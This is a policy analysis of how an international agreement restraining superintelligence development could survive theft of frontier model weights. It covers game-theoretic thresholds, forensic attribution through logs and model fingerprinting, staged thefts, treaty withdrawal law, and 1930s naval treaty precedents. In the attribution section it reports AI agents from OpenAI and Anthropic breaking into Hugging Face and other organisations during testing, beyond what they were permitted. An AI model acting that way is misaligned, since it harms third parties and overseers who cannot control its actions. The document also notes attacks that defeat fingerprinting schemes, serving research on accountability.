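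The 1.4 threshold also assumes that each member trusts the other to stay. Suppose a member thinks its partner may have decided to race this year. Before the theft, with R at 3, it should keep restraining unless it puts the chance of that above 94 percent. If the theft reduces R to 2, the figure falls to 86 percent, and it is 50 percent at 1.5 and zero at 1.4. An agreement that narrowly survives the loss could still collapse because each member suspects that the other is about to leave.

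### If the members aren't sure they can stop the outsider

*Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* (MIRI, 2025) considers a state outside the agreement that thinks it can build artificial superintelligence (ASI) before anyone stops it and decides to try. Other states would probably sabotage the project. But if they have computing hardware of their own and are "not certain the unsanctioned project can be stopped", they may abandon the agreement and race to build ASI too.

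MIRI discusses an outsider's own project and doesn't mention stolen weights, but its reasoning also applies to theft, because stolen weights give the outsider a much better starting point. In the game, suppose R returns to 3 if the members stop the outsider and falls to 0.5 if they fail. A member that must decide once should stay if it thinks the chance of stopping the outsider is at least 36 percent. In practice it could wait and see, which makes staying more attractive, unless the outsider is moving so fast that the member would lose the race by waiting.

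On these numbers, members need some confidence that they can stop the outsider, though not certainty, and that confidence depends partly on what they can see. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider a world in which states hold back because each threatens to sabotage the others' AI projects. They think it would remain stable only if states could see those projects clearly and had good ways to disrupt them. States probably have both while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. But a thief that skips the training run can do a lot with far fewer chips, so a theft could reduce the confidence members need to keep holding back.

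Several of MIRI's other worries about outsiders would also get worse after a theft:

- Members have to pay for monitoring outsiders, and small countries find this especially hard to afford. A stolen model that can run in many small sites would cost more to monitor.
- Researchers may move to countries outside the agreement. A country that has a frontier model and permits people to improve it would be an attractive place to go.
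- Firms outside the agreement can undercut firms that bear the cost of complying, and the disadvantaged firms then lobby their governments to stay out. A firm that got its model by theft would have the further advantage of not having paid to train it.
- A member may secretly move research to an outsider's territory. If the outsider already has the member's best model, there is less to move.

MIRI's draft agreement would make it harder for a member to leave and race. A member that withdraws must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters and other assets that could be used to build superintelligence, so a state that complied would lose the hardware it needed to race. If a former member races anyway, the remaining members can act against it as they would against any outsider. But a state that believed an outsider was about to win would have a strong reason to ignore the withdrawal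 requirement. If that state were the United States or China, it is hard to see who would make it comply.

### What the game leaves out

Real members would differ from each other, unlike the two in the game. If a theft left restraint worth 2.5 to one member and 1.2 to the other, the average would be above 1.4, but the second member would leave because its own value was below 1.4. A payment of 0.3 a year from the first member to the second would save the agreement, provided the second could rely on getting it.

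The game also leaves out the risk of catastrophe, which could make the agreement easier or harder to keep. If each year of racing carried a 10 percent chance of destroying both members, cheating would be less attractive, and they would keep the agreement with R as low as 0.93. If the thief created the same 10 percent risk and the members' restraint did nothing to reduce it, they would be less likely to survive to benefit from the agreement, and the threshold would rise to 1.76.

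A state that fully accepted MIRI's view of superintelligence would have no reason to cheat or to join a race that an outsider had started, since winning would be as bad as losing. MIRI's warning that members may join such a race makes sense only if some governments think the danger is smaller than MIRI claims, or think they would handle it better than the outsider would.

Domestic politics could make a government less patient than assumed in the game. A government facing an election, or an opposition that blames it for losing the country's best model, might value next year only 0.6 times as much as this year. It would then stay in the agreement only if R were at least 2.6, so a fairly small theft would make it leave.

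Finally, there may be several outsiders and several thefts. If members expect more thefts, the loss may not be bounded, even if the loss from a single theft is. Suppose that each theft takes 0.5 off R and that the annual risk stays at 5 percent. After three thefts R would be 1.5, which would be enough if members expected no more thefts. But a fourth would wipe out the remaining benefit. With that risk included, the agreement would be worth only 3.4 more to them than permanent racing, less than the 4 they could gain by cheating, so they would leave after the third theft.

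### The theft in *AI 2027*

The most detailed public account of a frontier model's theft is in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025), a fictional scenario of how AI might develop. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it their best guess and say it is only one of many possible futures. The scenario is useful for thinking through the steps of a theft, but it isn't evidence of what governments would do.

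In the scenario, China steals a model called Agent-2 from a fictional American company, OpenBrain, in February 2027. The model can triple the pace of the company's research on algorithms. The thieves use an insider's credentials to take small pieces of the weights from about 25 servers and finish in under two hours. An AI system that monitors network traffic detects the transfer, and the company tells the White House.

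In response, American military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team, and the president authorises retaliatory cyberattacks on DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer. By then 40 percent of China's AI computing power is at a single site with no outside network connections, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. DeepCent works to get Agent-2 running, and the following month OpenBrain uses thousands of copies of the same model to make major advances. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* includes a similar theft, but it adds little independent support because it also comes from the AI Futures Project.

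*AI 2027* has no restraint agreement for the theft to end. In the game's terms, both countries are already racing. The thief is also the victim's main rival, which would be the other member of a restraint agreement, not an outsider. If China had signed such an agreement and then stolen the model to develop it further, it would have been cheating. The failed retaliation is closer to the case considered here because it leaves the United States in the position MIRI describes, with plenty of chips and a rival it has been unable to stop.

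In the scenario, Chinese leaders think they can probably steal OpenBrain's weights only once, since the company will improve its security afterwards. They wonder whether to take Agent-1 immediately or wait for a better model and risk facing better security. Under a freeze, there would be no better model to wait for, and a delay would only give the members time to protect the one they had. The risk of theft might therefore be highest in the agreement's first years, when the members have had the least time to learn whether they can trust each other.

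## Finding out who took the weights and whether a member helped

Members that want to forgive thefts but punish cheating need to be able to tell them apart. They need to know whether anyone copied the weights, which model the weights belong to, who has them now, and whether a member allowed the copying. The evidence tends to get weaker in that order. The victim may be able to answer the first question from its records within days. The last question depends on what a few people knew and intended, and a rival has little reason to believe the victim's account of that.

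### Whether anyone copied the weights

A thief leaves the original weights in place, so the main evidence of copying is in the victim's logs. These record which accounts opened the files, which machines they connected to and how much data left the network. An investigator who knows where to look may need only hours, but it can take far longer for anyone to suspect a theft.

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face shows how such delays arise. OpenAI's models broke into the platform during a cybersecurity test and took private code and data, so this was not a theft of frontier weights. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

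- 27 June: A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could go on.
- 5 July: Staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service, and took the service offline. Testing resumed two days later.
- 11–13 July: The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
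- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.
- 19 July: Another alert went off at OpenAI, with no apparent link to Hugging Face.
- 20 July: OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause. It said so publicly a day later.

OpenAI therefore made the connection a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim had announced it. The findings were still changing in late August, when the research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked directly, instead of one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Anthropic was slower to discover its own incidents. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the company began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure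 and found that its models had hacked into three organisations, starting as early as April.

A rival government would find a victim's logs hard to trust, because the victim or an intruder with administrator access could have edited them. The members could have each developer send the agreement's technical body a short cryptographic digest of its logs every day. The digest would reveal nothing about the contents, but if somebody altered the logs later, they would no longer match it. The digest would not expose a log that was false from the start.

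They could also make copying slower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests restricting how much data can pass in and out of a group of chips, so that the chips can answer users' questions but can't take part in a larger training run. The same restriction would slow a thief copying weights over the network, though not an employee who carries them out on a hard drive. At 10 megabits per second, an arbitrary figure, copying out a terabyte of weights would take about nine days, compared with under two hours for the theft in *AI 2027*.

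### Which model the outsider is running

The first sign of a theft may instead be that an outsider has a suspiciously good model. Researchers have developed provenance tests, often called fingerprinting, that estimate whether one model was derived from another.

These tests work best on the weights themselves. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of openly published models by the patterns in their weights. Pairs built on the same base model stood out clearly on the paper's measure and on older ones. If a member's intelligence service obtained a copy of the outsider's weights, it could probably determine quickly whether they came from the stolen ones.

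More often the members would see only the text that the outsider's model produces. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) notes a significant gap in performance between tests that can examine a model's internals and those that can't. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes one of the better tests that don't need the internals. It finds multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model rarely does, then puts 40 of them to the suspect model. In one example, a related model gave the original's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model did so for 10. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces small typing errors into a question and checks whether the original's and the suspect's answers change in the same way.

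The table shows what share of related models each test identifies when the testers set it to wrongly flag 1 percent of unrelated ones. REEF, an older method, examines a model's internal activity.

| Test | What the tester needs from the suspect | Models tested | Related models found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stemma | Text only | 770 pairs, 1.7 to 14 billion parameters | 87.8% |
| Best older tests on the same pairs | Text only | As above | 19.4% |
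| SetPrint | Text only | 13 originals and 149 suspects | 40.3% |
| REEF | Access to internals | As for SetPrint | 63.4% |

The error rates depend heavily on conditions that an outsider controls. When Zhang and colleagues put questions to every model in the same plain format, the best older test found 81.6 percent of related models, up from 19.4 percent. The largest models they tested are also far smaller than a frontier model with a trillion parameters, so these rates may not carry over.

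Even the best of these rates is too poor for a general search. Suppose the members test 200 foreign models, one of which descends from the stolen weights. At Stemma's rates they should expect about two false alarms and 0.9 correct ones, so any given alarm would have only about a 31 percent chance of being correct. The test is much more useful against a single suspect. If other evidence already makes it 50 percent likely that a particular outsider has the model, a positive result raises the probability to about 99 percent and a negative one lowers it to 11 percent. With SetPrint, a positive result raises it almost as much, but a negative one lowers it only to 38 percent.

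These calculations assume that the thief does nothing to hide the model's origin. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) makes the same assumption. On models of up to 4 billion parameters, its test finds 80 to 90 percent of derived models, and 90 to 95 percent of its matches are correct. The paper explains that the test can miss a heavily retrained model and can wrongly flag one trained independently on similar data. A state that steals frontier weights would presumably try to disguise them. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that completely defeated ten recent fingerprinting schemes while leaving the models useful.

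Investigators could also mistake distillation for theft, and Zhang and colleagues' benchmark counts distilled models among the related ones. Tests designed to detect distillation look promising but are at an early stage. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, detected every distilled model in a preliminary study with one small teacher model, at a significance level of 0.02. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports near-perfect identification of the teacher in controlled experiments, but cautions that the ancestry of real models is so entangled that the right answer is often ambiguous.

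### What a rival would accept as a match

People already use fingerprints to accuse companies of deriving their models from others. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) claims, based on statistics of the weights, that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE appears to derive from Qwen-2.5 14B, a model by Alibaba, another Chinese company. Qwen's weights are public, so sceptics can redo that half of the comparison themselves. They couldn't if the original were a secret frontier model. Stemma, for example, needs the probabilities that the original model gives to each answer, which only its owner can supply.

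So a rival would have to consider that the owner might cheat. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) shows that a dishonest accuser can find inputs on which an independent model behaves as though it were stolen. Registering fingerprints in advance helps only partly. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes how a dishonest developer could register a fingerprint designed to match other people's models, then claim any of those models whose developers register later.

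The technical body would do better to choose the questions and put them to both models itself. It would need to be sure that the victim had supplied the real model, and the victim would need to be sure that the inspectors couldn't copy it. Scher and Thiergart think secure areas on AI chips could eventually meet both needs by running only code that both sides have approved, though they doubt that existing chips would resist attack by a well-resourced state.

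The owner could also mark the model before any theft. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) mentions making a model memorise a random string, called a canary, and later checking whether a suspect model has memorised it too. If the technical body chose the string, the owner would find it much harder to fake a match. If each data centre held a copy with a different string, the string could also show which copy had leaked. However, a thief might find and remove the string.

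The same work offers tests of whether the suspect's text depends statistically on the owner's particular training run. These tests don't require changing the model, and they have provable limits on false accusations. One method retrains copies of the model from an intermediate stage, which a restraint agreement might not permit. Under the MIRI draft's post-training ceiling, the owner of a model the size of Grok 4 could repeat only the last 0.02 percent of its training.

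### Who has the weights

If an outsider kept the model to itself, the members couldn't test the model's answers. They would have to rely on traces of the attack, such as the servers and accounts it used, and on intelligence about the outsider. They might take months to find the culprit, or never find it.

The Hugging Face case suggests how a joint investigation could produce evidence that both sides trust. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the account that held the files. Each company had found these details separately, so the match was hard to dismiss.

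Members could copy this by giving the technical body their lists of suspicious servers, accounts and files before they see each other's. A government often can't reveal how it learned something without losing the source, but a rival might accept a conclusion that its own intelligence service had reached independently. But the case was unusually easy in one respect, because the culprit had good logs and chose to share them. A state that had stolen a frontier model would not share its logs with investigators.

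Investigators would also have to agree on their tools. Hugging Face used a Chinese model for its forensic analysis because the safeguards on proprietary models had blocked its requests, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. American and Chinese investigators might each object to letting a model from the other country read their logs.

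### Whether a member allowed it

A member could stage a theft in two ways. It could pass its model to a friendly outsider, which would then continue the research the member had promised to stop. Or it could invent a theft to justify resuming development after secretly preparing to do so.

Logs are least helpful for working out whether a member helped, because an employee who steals the weights for a foreign government and one who hands them over on orders from above may use the same account and copy the same files. Investigators would have to ask who approved the access, whether anyone had loosened security shortly before, and whether money, chips or research results later passed between the member and the outsider. Some of those benefits might not appear for a year or more. An invented theft would also be hard to disprove, because the accused outsider can't easily prove that it doesn't have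 the model.

A rival is unlikely to accept the victim's denial that it staged the theft, and the victim can't prove that nobody gave a secret order. The best it can do is open its records and let its staff be questioned, so that a staged theft would require many people to lie consistently. Scher and Thiergart think that interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective and have strong precedents.

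### Deterring staged thefts

The two-member game shows how good the investigators have to be. At a 5 percent annual risk of theft, a two-year suspension was long enough to deter a member from passing off its own cheating as a theft, but a one-year suspension was not. Now suppose that the annual risk, p, is 0.1 and that each reported theft suspends the agreement for k years. A member that stages one gains 4 from a year of secret racing, but gets the full value of the agreement, W, back only after the suspension. Staging is therefore worth 4 + δ^(k+1)W, while honesty is worth W, so members stay honest if

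W(1 − δ^(k+1)) ≥ T − P = 4

The left side is what the cheat gives up. It is 3.5 for a one-year suspension and 4.6 for a two-year one, so two years is still enough but one is not.

That assumes nobody ever finds out the theft was staged. If investigators expose a staged theft with probability q, and exposure ends the agreement for good, the condition becomes W(1 − (1 − q)δ^(k+1)) ≥ 4. The table gives the smallest q that deters staging. In the last column, exposure suspends the agreement for ten years instead of ending it, since members might not carry out the harsher threat.

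| Suspension after a reported theft | Cost of staging without exposure | Exposure needed if it ends the agreement | Exposure needed if it brings a ten-year suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 11% | 17% |
| 1 year | 3.5 | 3.5% | 5.6% |
| 2 years | 4.6 | None | None |

Mild responses are safe only where investigators can tell theft from collusion, but on these numbers the investigators don't need to succeed often. This result depends on how much a member could gain by cheating. If a secret year of racing were worth 8 instead of 4, a two-year suspension would no longer be enough by itself, and a one-year suspension would need a 30 percent chance of exposure. A member close to a decisive breakthrough might expect to gain that much or more.

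### Blaming a member that did nothing wrong

Investigators who look for collusion will sometimes find it where there was none. Suppose they wrongly blame the victim of a real theft 10 percent of the time, and each false finding ends the agreement. With a one-year suspension, W then falls from 18.3 to 17.1, the same value as when members always suspend for two years and don't investigate collusion. At any higher error rate, members would do better with the automatic two-year suspension, which already deters them from staging thefts.

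Most reported thefts would probably be real, so the share of accusations that are false would be higher than the error rate suggests. If 10 out of 100 reports were staged, and investigators exposed half of those but wrongly blamed 5 percent of the genuine victims, they would catch five cheats and punish four or five innocent members. If they wrongly blamed only 1 percent, they would punish about one innocent member.

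No one has published an error rate for detecting collusion. The 1 percent in the fingerprinting studies is the rate of wrongly linking two models, and even a perfect match between the victim's model and the outsider's could still result from a theft without collusion. Zhang and colleagues advise against relying on their scores alone for attribution or enforcement, even on the narrower question of where a model came from.

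### Getting victims to report

A victim may prefer to hide a theft, because reporting it starts a suspension, embarrasses the victim and invites rivals to examine its security. In the game, a report that leads to a one-year suspension reduces the value of the agreement to the victim by 10 percent. If members treat a hidden theft as collusion and end the agreement when they discover it, the victim gains by hiding the theft whenever it thinks the chance of discovery is below 10 percent. A two-year suspension raises that threshold to 19 percent, so the longer suspension that deters staged thefts also gives victims more reason to hide real ones. Adding a 10 percent risk of false blame to a one-year suspension also raises the threshold to 19 percent.

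In the game, an unreported theft does no harm, which makes staying silent look better than it is. In practice, the other members would lose time they could have spent tracing the copy and limiting its use.

The simplest remedy is a duty to report within a few days, but its effect depends on when the deadline starts to run. OpenAI would have met a three-day deadline that ran from 20 July, when it recognised its likely role, but not one that ran from the attack. A deadline that runs from recognition is easy to abuse, because a member can claim it had not yet understood what it was seeing. OpenAI admits in its report that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, and says that leaders responsible for incident response didn't see the significance of the agents' communication in early July. A more objective trigger would be an unexplained copy of the full weights, or an intruder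 gaining administrator control of a system that stores them. Members should be allowed to submit an incomplete first report, since the account of the Hugging Face attack changed so much in the following weeks.

Members would be less tempted to hide a theft if reporting it promptly lowered their risk of being falsely blamed. They could all promise not to treat a prompt report as evidence of collusion, and to be lenient about any security failures it reveals. They couldn't promise immunity for collusion, because a member that staged a theft could also report it promptly.

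Inspecting the victim's security would help to show whether the thieves overcame reasonable protections or the victim made the theft easy, but only if inspectors knew what the security had been like beforehand. Regular inspections would provide that baseline. They would also reveal the victim's weaknesses to rivals if another member's officials carried them out, so the technical body's staff would be a better choice, although they could also leak what they learned.

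Whistleblowers are the best hope of learning about an order that nobody wrote down. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) relies on them, along with challenge inspections, to expose secret training networks, and the draft agreement offers incentives and a safe harbour to researchers who come forward. MIRI argues that such a network would need technicians to visit tens of thousands of sites, and that one of them would probably talk. A staged theft might need only two people, an official and an engineer with a hard drive. Members could raise that number by requiring several people from different organisations to approve any access to a complete set of weights. A member staging a theft would then have to recruit more accomplices, and investigators would have more people to interview.

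## Resuming development together

If a theft has made restraint less worthwhile, the members can agree to relax or end it. Each could then train better models without breaking a promise to the other. How they choose to resume development determines how much restraint remains.

### Four forms of resumption

The simplest way to resume development together is to end the agreement. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this at any time if all the parties consent. No limits would then remain, and members that later wanted them back would have to negotiate a new agreement while racing each other to develop AI.

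The members could also keep the agreement, including its inspections and chip tracking, but raise the training cap by a fixed step. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council would decide, so the United States and China would both have to consent. Scher and colleagues allow the thresholds to change after the agreement takes effect. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, envisions a series of gradual increases and notes that a large enough increase would be equivalent to ending the agreement.

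A suspension requires the same consent, but the old limits return on a fixed date unless the members decide otherwise. A short suspension reduces the agreement's value only a little, as the two-member game showed, but when it ends, members will still have the models they trained during it.

Finally, the members could run a single development project together while everyone else, including their own companies, stays under the old limits. The project's governing body would decide how fast to go. Finke thinks this might require unprecedented coordination, and that the project could become powerful compared with any one member. A joint project would give thieves fewer places to attack than several competing companies would, but one successful theft could take the best work of all the members. It would also take too long to negotiate to be much use as a response to a theft, unless the members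 had designed most of it beforehand.

### Why members might prefer to resume openly

The best argument for resumption is that members will not accept being overtaken, whatever they have signed. Finke assumes that no member can switch off another's chips, so great powers would comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputations. Concern for reputation is a weak restraint on a government that expects an outsider to reach superintelligence first. Such a government will probably resume anyway, in secret if it has no lawful way to do so. Its partners would then have to guess how far it had got. If members resumed openly, inspectors would stay in the data centres and some limits could survive.

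The American government made a similar calculation in 1936, when Japan wanted to keep more submarines than the London Naval Treaty of 1930 allowed. The treaty limited the tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines that the United States, Britain and Japan could have, but its "escalator clause" let a party exceed its limits if an outsider's shipbuilding threatened it. A memorandum by Turner and Dooman, two State Department officials, records that the American government suggested Japan use this clause. The Americans accepted Japan as the "sole judge" of whether its security required the extra submarines, provided it followed the treaty's own procedure.

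Japan had apparently meant to keep the submarines anyway, so the clause let it do lawfully what would probably have been a breach. But the clause was supposed to apply only when an outsider built new ships, and in the memorandum Japan cited just "the present international situation". If each member can judge its own needs, such a clause can excuse almost any departure.

### When resuming would help

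A theft lets the outsider catch up with the members but not pass them, so resuming development to avoid being overtaken makes sense only if the outsider can improve the stolen model. If the outsider can only run it, it will still have the stolen model after the members build a better one. A better model might help the members defend against misuse, for example by finding software flaws before the thief does, but that would justify a narrow exception for defensive work more than a general resumption.

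Whether the members need to resume at once depends on how fast the outsider can improve. On the earlier scale, which uses invented numbers, the members have paused at 60 and can advance 20 points a year. A thief with few chips might advance only 5 points a year. If the members wait a year, the thief will be at 65, and they can catch up within four months of resuming. If they notice a year later and so wait two years, catching up takes eight months. They can therefore wait and watch such a thief. But if the thief advances as fast as they do, they can never regain the lead by resuming later. Resuming promptly is much easier to justify against an outsider with plenty of chips and researchers, and few outsiders have both.

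Waiting also requires members to see what the outsider is doing. They might detect a large training run, but a better algorithm that runs on a few hundred chips could stay hidden for a long time. Members that expect to miss such an improvement have more reason to resume early.

Resuming also creates better models to steal. On the same scale, a one-year suspension would take the members from 60 to 80. If the next thief could work as fast as the members, its breakout time would then fall from 18 months to six. An 18-month suspension would take the members themselves to the dangerous capability. If the chance of theft is 5 percent a year, there is a 40 percent chance that someone steals the improved model within ten years. The risk is probably higher just after a theft, because at least one attacker has found a way in and the victim may not have closed it yet.

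The size of the step matters too, and a very low cap complicates the choice. Members would have to raise the MIRI draft's cap more than 500-fold to build a model clearly better than Grok 4 from scratch with present methods, which would leave little of the agreement. Raising the ceiling on post-training would be more useful because it would let members improve the models they already have, but a thief holding one of those models could match post-training more easily than any other kind of development.

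Finke also argues that companies with money at stake will try to satisfy any condition for relaxing the limits, whether or not the danger has passed. If a theft automatically raised the cap, a company that wanted to train a bigger model would benefit from being robbed. It could make a theft more likely by spending a little less on security, without having to stage one.

### Leaving under the treaty's own terms

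A member that can't persuade the others to resume may want to withdraw on its own. Many arms-control treaties permit this if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised a country's supreme interests, and the country decides for itself whether they have. According to Finke, the notice period is three months for the Biological Weapons Convention, six for the START treaty on nuclear arms and twelve for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

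The United States has used such a clause in response to threats from outside a treaty. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. When President George W. Bush announced the American withdrawal in 2001, he argued that the treaty hindered protection against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". He did not name Russia, which had succeeded the Soviet Union as the other party, as the threat. A member of an AI agreement could make a similar argument for withdrawing after a theft.

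The MIRI draft's extraordinary-events clause would be of little use to a member that wanted to resume development, because the member would have to give up its large chip clusters during its twelve months' notice. *Article XV*, If Anyone Builds It's web version of the draft's withdrawal article, also requires the member to give up chipmaking equipment and help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI.

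A state that followed these rules would end up weaker against the thief than if it had stayed in the agreement. It can lawfully resume development only by persuading the Executive Council to change the limits. If the Council refuses, a member determined to resume will do better by cheating than by giving notice of withdrawal.

Finke recommends a much shorter notice period of four months. Finke reasons that an outsider that has been well behind, and then acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit, still has to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that can leave within that time can stay ahead. Four months is fairly short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites. Without a capable outsider, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

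Finke's outsider gains chips, and the members get some warning because construction takes time. A thief who steals weights may be running them before the members know about the theft. Four months is the time an outsider needs to catch up, and a thief has already caught up, so by that logic the notice period after a theft should be zero.

But the members need time to stop the outsider from getting ahead, so the better measure is how long the outsider would take to do so. By the earlier estimate, a thief with 1,600 H100s might need about four years to train a much better model, or two if the stolen model helped a great deal. Even twelve months' notice would be tolerable against that thief, but four months might be too long against an outsider with as many chips as a member.

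A member that keeps its chips also needs less of a head start than one that has to build a data centre. With 200,000 H100s, it could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about seven weeks. A notice period after a theft is therefore mainly useful for giving the other members time to check what happened and try to change the departing member's mind. Three or four months seems reasonable, since the account of the Hugging Face attack was still changing more than a month later. Twelve months would also be enough, but surrendering chips would remain an obstacle however long the notice was.

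### Fundamental change of circumstances

A treaty might have no withdrawal clause, or one that a member finds too slow. The member could then turn to Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which concerns fundamental changes of circumstances. To rely on it, a state must show that:

- the parties did not foresee the change;
- the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent; and
- the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations they still have to perform.

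Finke thinks one likely case is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members have. The condition about consent would be fairly easy to meet, since each member agreed to hold back on the understanding that nobody else would reach the frontier. The other conditions look harder to meet. People have warned about the theft of weights for years, so the members could hardly call it unforeseen, least of all if the agreement mentioned it. And members would still have the same obligation after a theft, not to train above the cap. The theft makes that promise less attractive to keep but doesn't add to what it requires.

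The International Court of Justice applies the rule strictly. In 1997 it rejected Hungary's attempt to use it to escape a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube, even though communism had collapsed and the project's economic prospects had worsened. A member that relied on Article 62 after a theft would probably lose the legal argument, but it might still make the argument if it had no other.

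Under the Convention, a state that meets the conditions of Article 62 may suspend the treaty instead of leaving or ending it. It must give at least three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. The United States has never ratified the Convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law. These rules don't apply to an agreement among companies, which would depend on its own terms and ordinary contract law.

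### The naval escalator clauses

The closest precedent for a joint resumption is from the 1930s, when members of a naval treaty raised their limits because of a state that had refused to join. No theft was involved, but the members also had to preserve their agreement while an outsider not bound by it might be getting ahead.

Article 21 of the 1930 *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, let a party that felt threatened by an outsider's new ships increase its own tonnage. The party had to tell the others how much extra tonnage it required and why, but could then go ahead without waiting. The other parties could make proportionate increases in the same kinds of ship, so one member's response to an outsider could raise the limits for everyone.

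Japan then left the system. It wanted to end the older Washington Naval Treaty, which had set fixed ratios between the great powers' fleets. According to a Japanese note published by the US State Department, Japan had asked the other powers to give notice of termination jointly. None agreed, so it gave notice alone.

The United States, Britain and France signed a second London treaty in March 1936, which kept battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 14 inches. The gun limit would rise automatically to 16 inches if any of the Washington powers failed to join by April 1937. Japan did not join, so Britain and the United States both gained the right to fit larger guns. According to Navy General Board, a naval history website, Britain had to order the guns for its 1937 battleships before the deadline and so had to use the smaller size. The American schedule ran later, so the US Navy was able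 to fit the larger guns.

Article 25 of the new treaty, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, set out a procedure for when an outsider authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits. Ship sizes did not increase automatically. Each party could depart from the limits only as far as its national security required, and it had to tell the others exactly what it proposed and why. The parties then had to consult to keep the departures to a minimum. After three months each party was free to go ahead, subject to anything they had agreed.

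Early in 1938 the three governments suspected that Japan was building battleships above the limit and asked it for information. Japan refused. In its reply, which Papers Past's *DETAILS REFUSED* reproduces from a newspaper of the time, Japan objected that the request implied it was violating treaties it had not signed. It saw no logic in treating its silence as evidence of oversized ships, and warned that it would have to change its own plans if the others built more.

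In a telegram of 8 March, Hull (1938), the American secretary of state, conceded that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that an outsider had exceeded the limits. He proposed to rely on Japan's refusal to answer. According to one of his drafts, this refusal left the members no alternative but to accept the reports they had received. He also wanted no new upper limit, and warned that the United States might act alone if the talks dragged on.

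Britain and France wanted to keep some limit on battleship size. The American ambassador, Kennedy, reported that at a meeting in London on 12 April, British officials insisted that any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none. The French feared that without one, other European powers would build bigger battleships and eventually bigger ships of other kinds. The Americans gave way in May, largely because of the British arguments, but Hull would go no lower than 45,000 tons. He told Kennedy to offer the British either that limit or no limit at all.

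On 30 June the three countries signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons and kept the 16-inch limit on guns. The minister who announced it to the House of Commons admitted that the new tonnage limit was higher than Britain had wanted, but said it was the lowest the three could agree on (Hansard, 1938). Britain would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped that other European powers would do the same.

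### What the 1938 increase achieved

The suspicion about Japan was correct. Navypedia's *YAMATO battleships* shows that Japan had laid down the *Yamato* in November 1937, months before it refused to answer, and that the finished ship was nearly 40 percent heavier than even the new limit. American naval intelligence didn't learn the ship's true size until after the war, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Yamato 1941 Part I* (2020). So the members were right to act on incomplete evidence, but they greatly underestimated what Japan was doing.

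The agreement survived the increase. Germany signed a matching protocol with Britain on the same day, although a newspaper linked to Hermann Göring had hinted in April that Germany might build 42,000-ton ships if Britain did so first. The Soviet Union followed in July, as the Timaru Herald's *NAVAL POLICY* (1938) reported. Italy joined in December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938). By the end of the year, Japan was the only major naval power outside the new limit.

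Nobody can tell whether the limit would have lasted, because the Second World War began fourteen months after the protocol. In that time the United States prepared the 45,000-ton *Iowa* class, and Britain laid down two battleships of about 40,000 tons. The treaty provided for talks in 1940 on whether the parties could agree to smaller battleships, but the war prevented the talks.

The three months of compulsory consultation are the most encouraging part of this story for an AI agreement, because the Americans entered the talks wanting no limit and accepted one. But the most ambitious member set the figure, and Hull said it came from a study of American needs, not of Japanese ships. If AI members negotiated a higher training cap after a theft, the member most eager to train would have the same advantage, because it could threaten to leave.

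The treaty was also inconsistent about when parties had to return to the old limits. Under Article 24, a party at war could suspend its obligations, but once the fighting stopped, the parties had to consult on a date for restoring them. A party that departed from the limits because of a non-member's ships could continue to do so for the rest of the treaty. After a theft, members that want a suspension would do better to copy the wartime clause, but set the date for restoring the limits at the start instead of leaving it to later talks.

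Two differences make the precedent less reassuring. Battleships took years to build, so the treaty members lost little by talking for three months. Larger ships also gave the members more security without giving Japan a larger ship, whereas the outsider that provoked the members into building a better AI model may steal a copy of it.

### The hydrogen bomb decision of 1950

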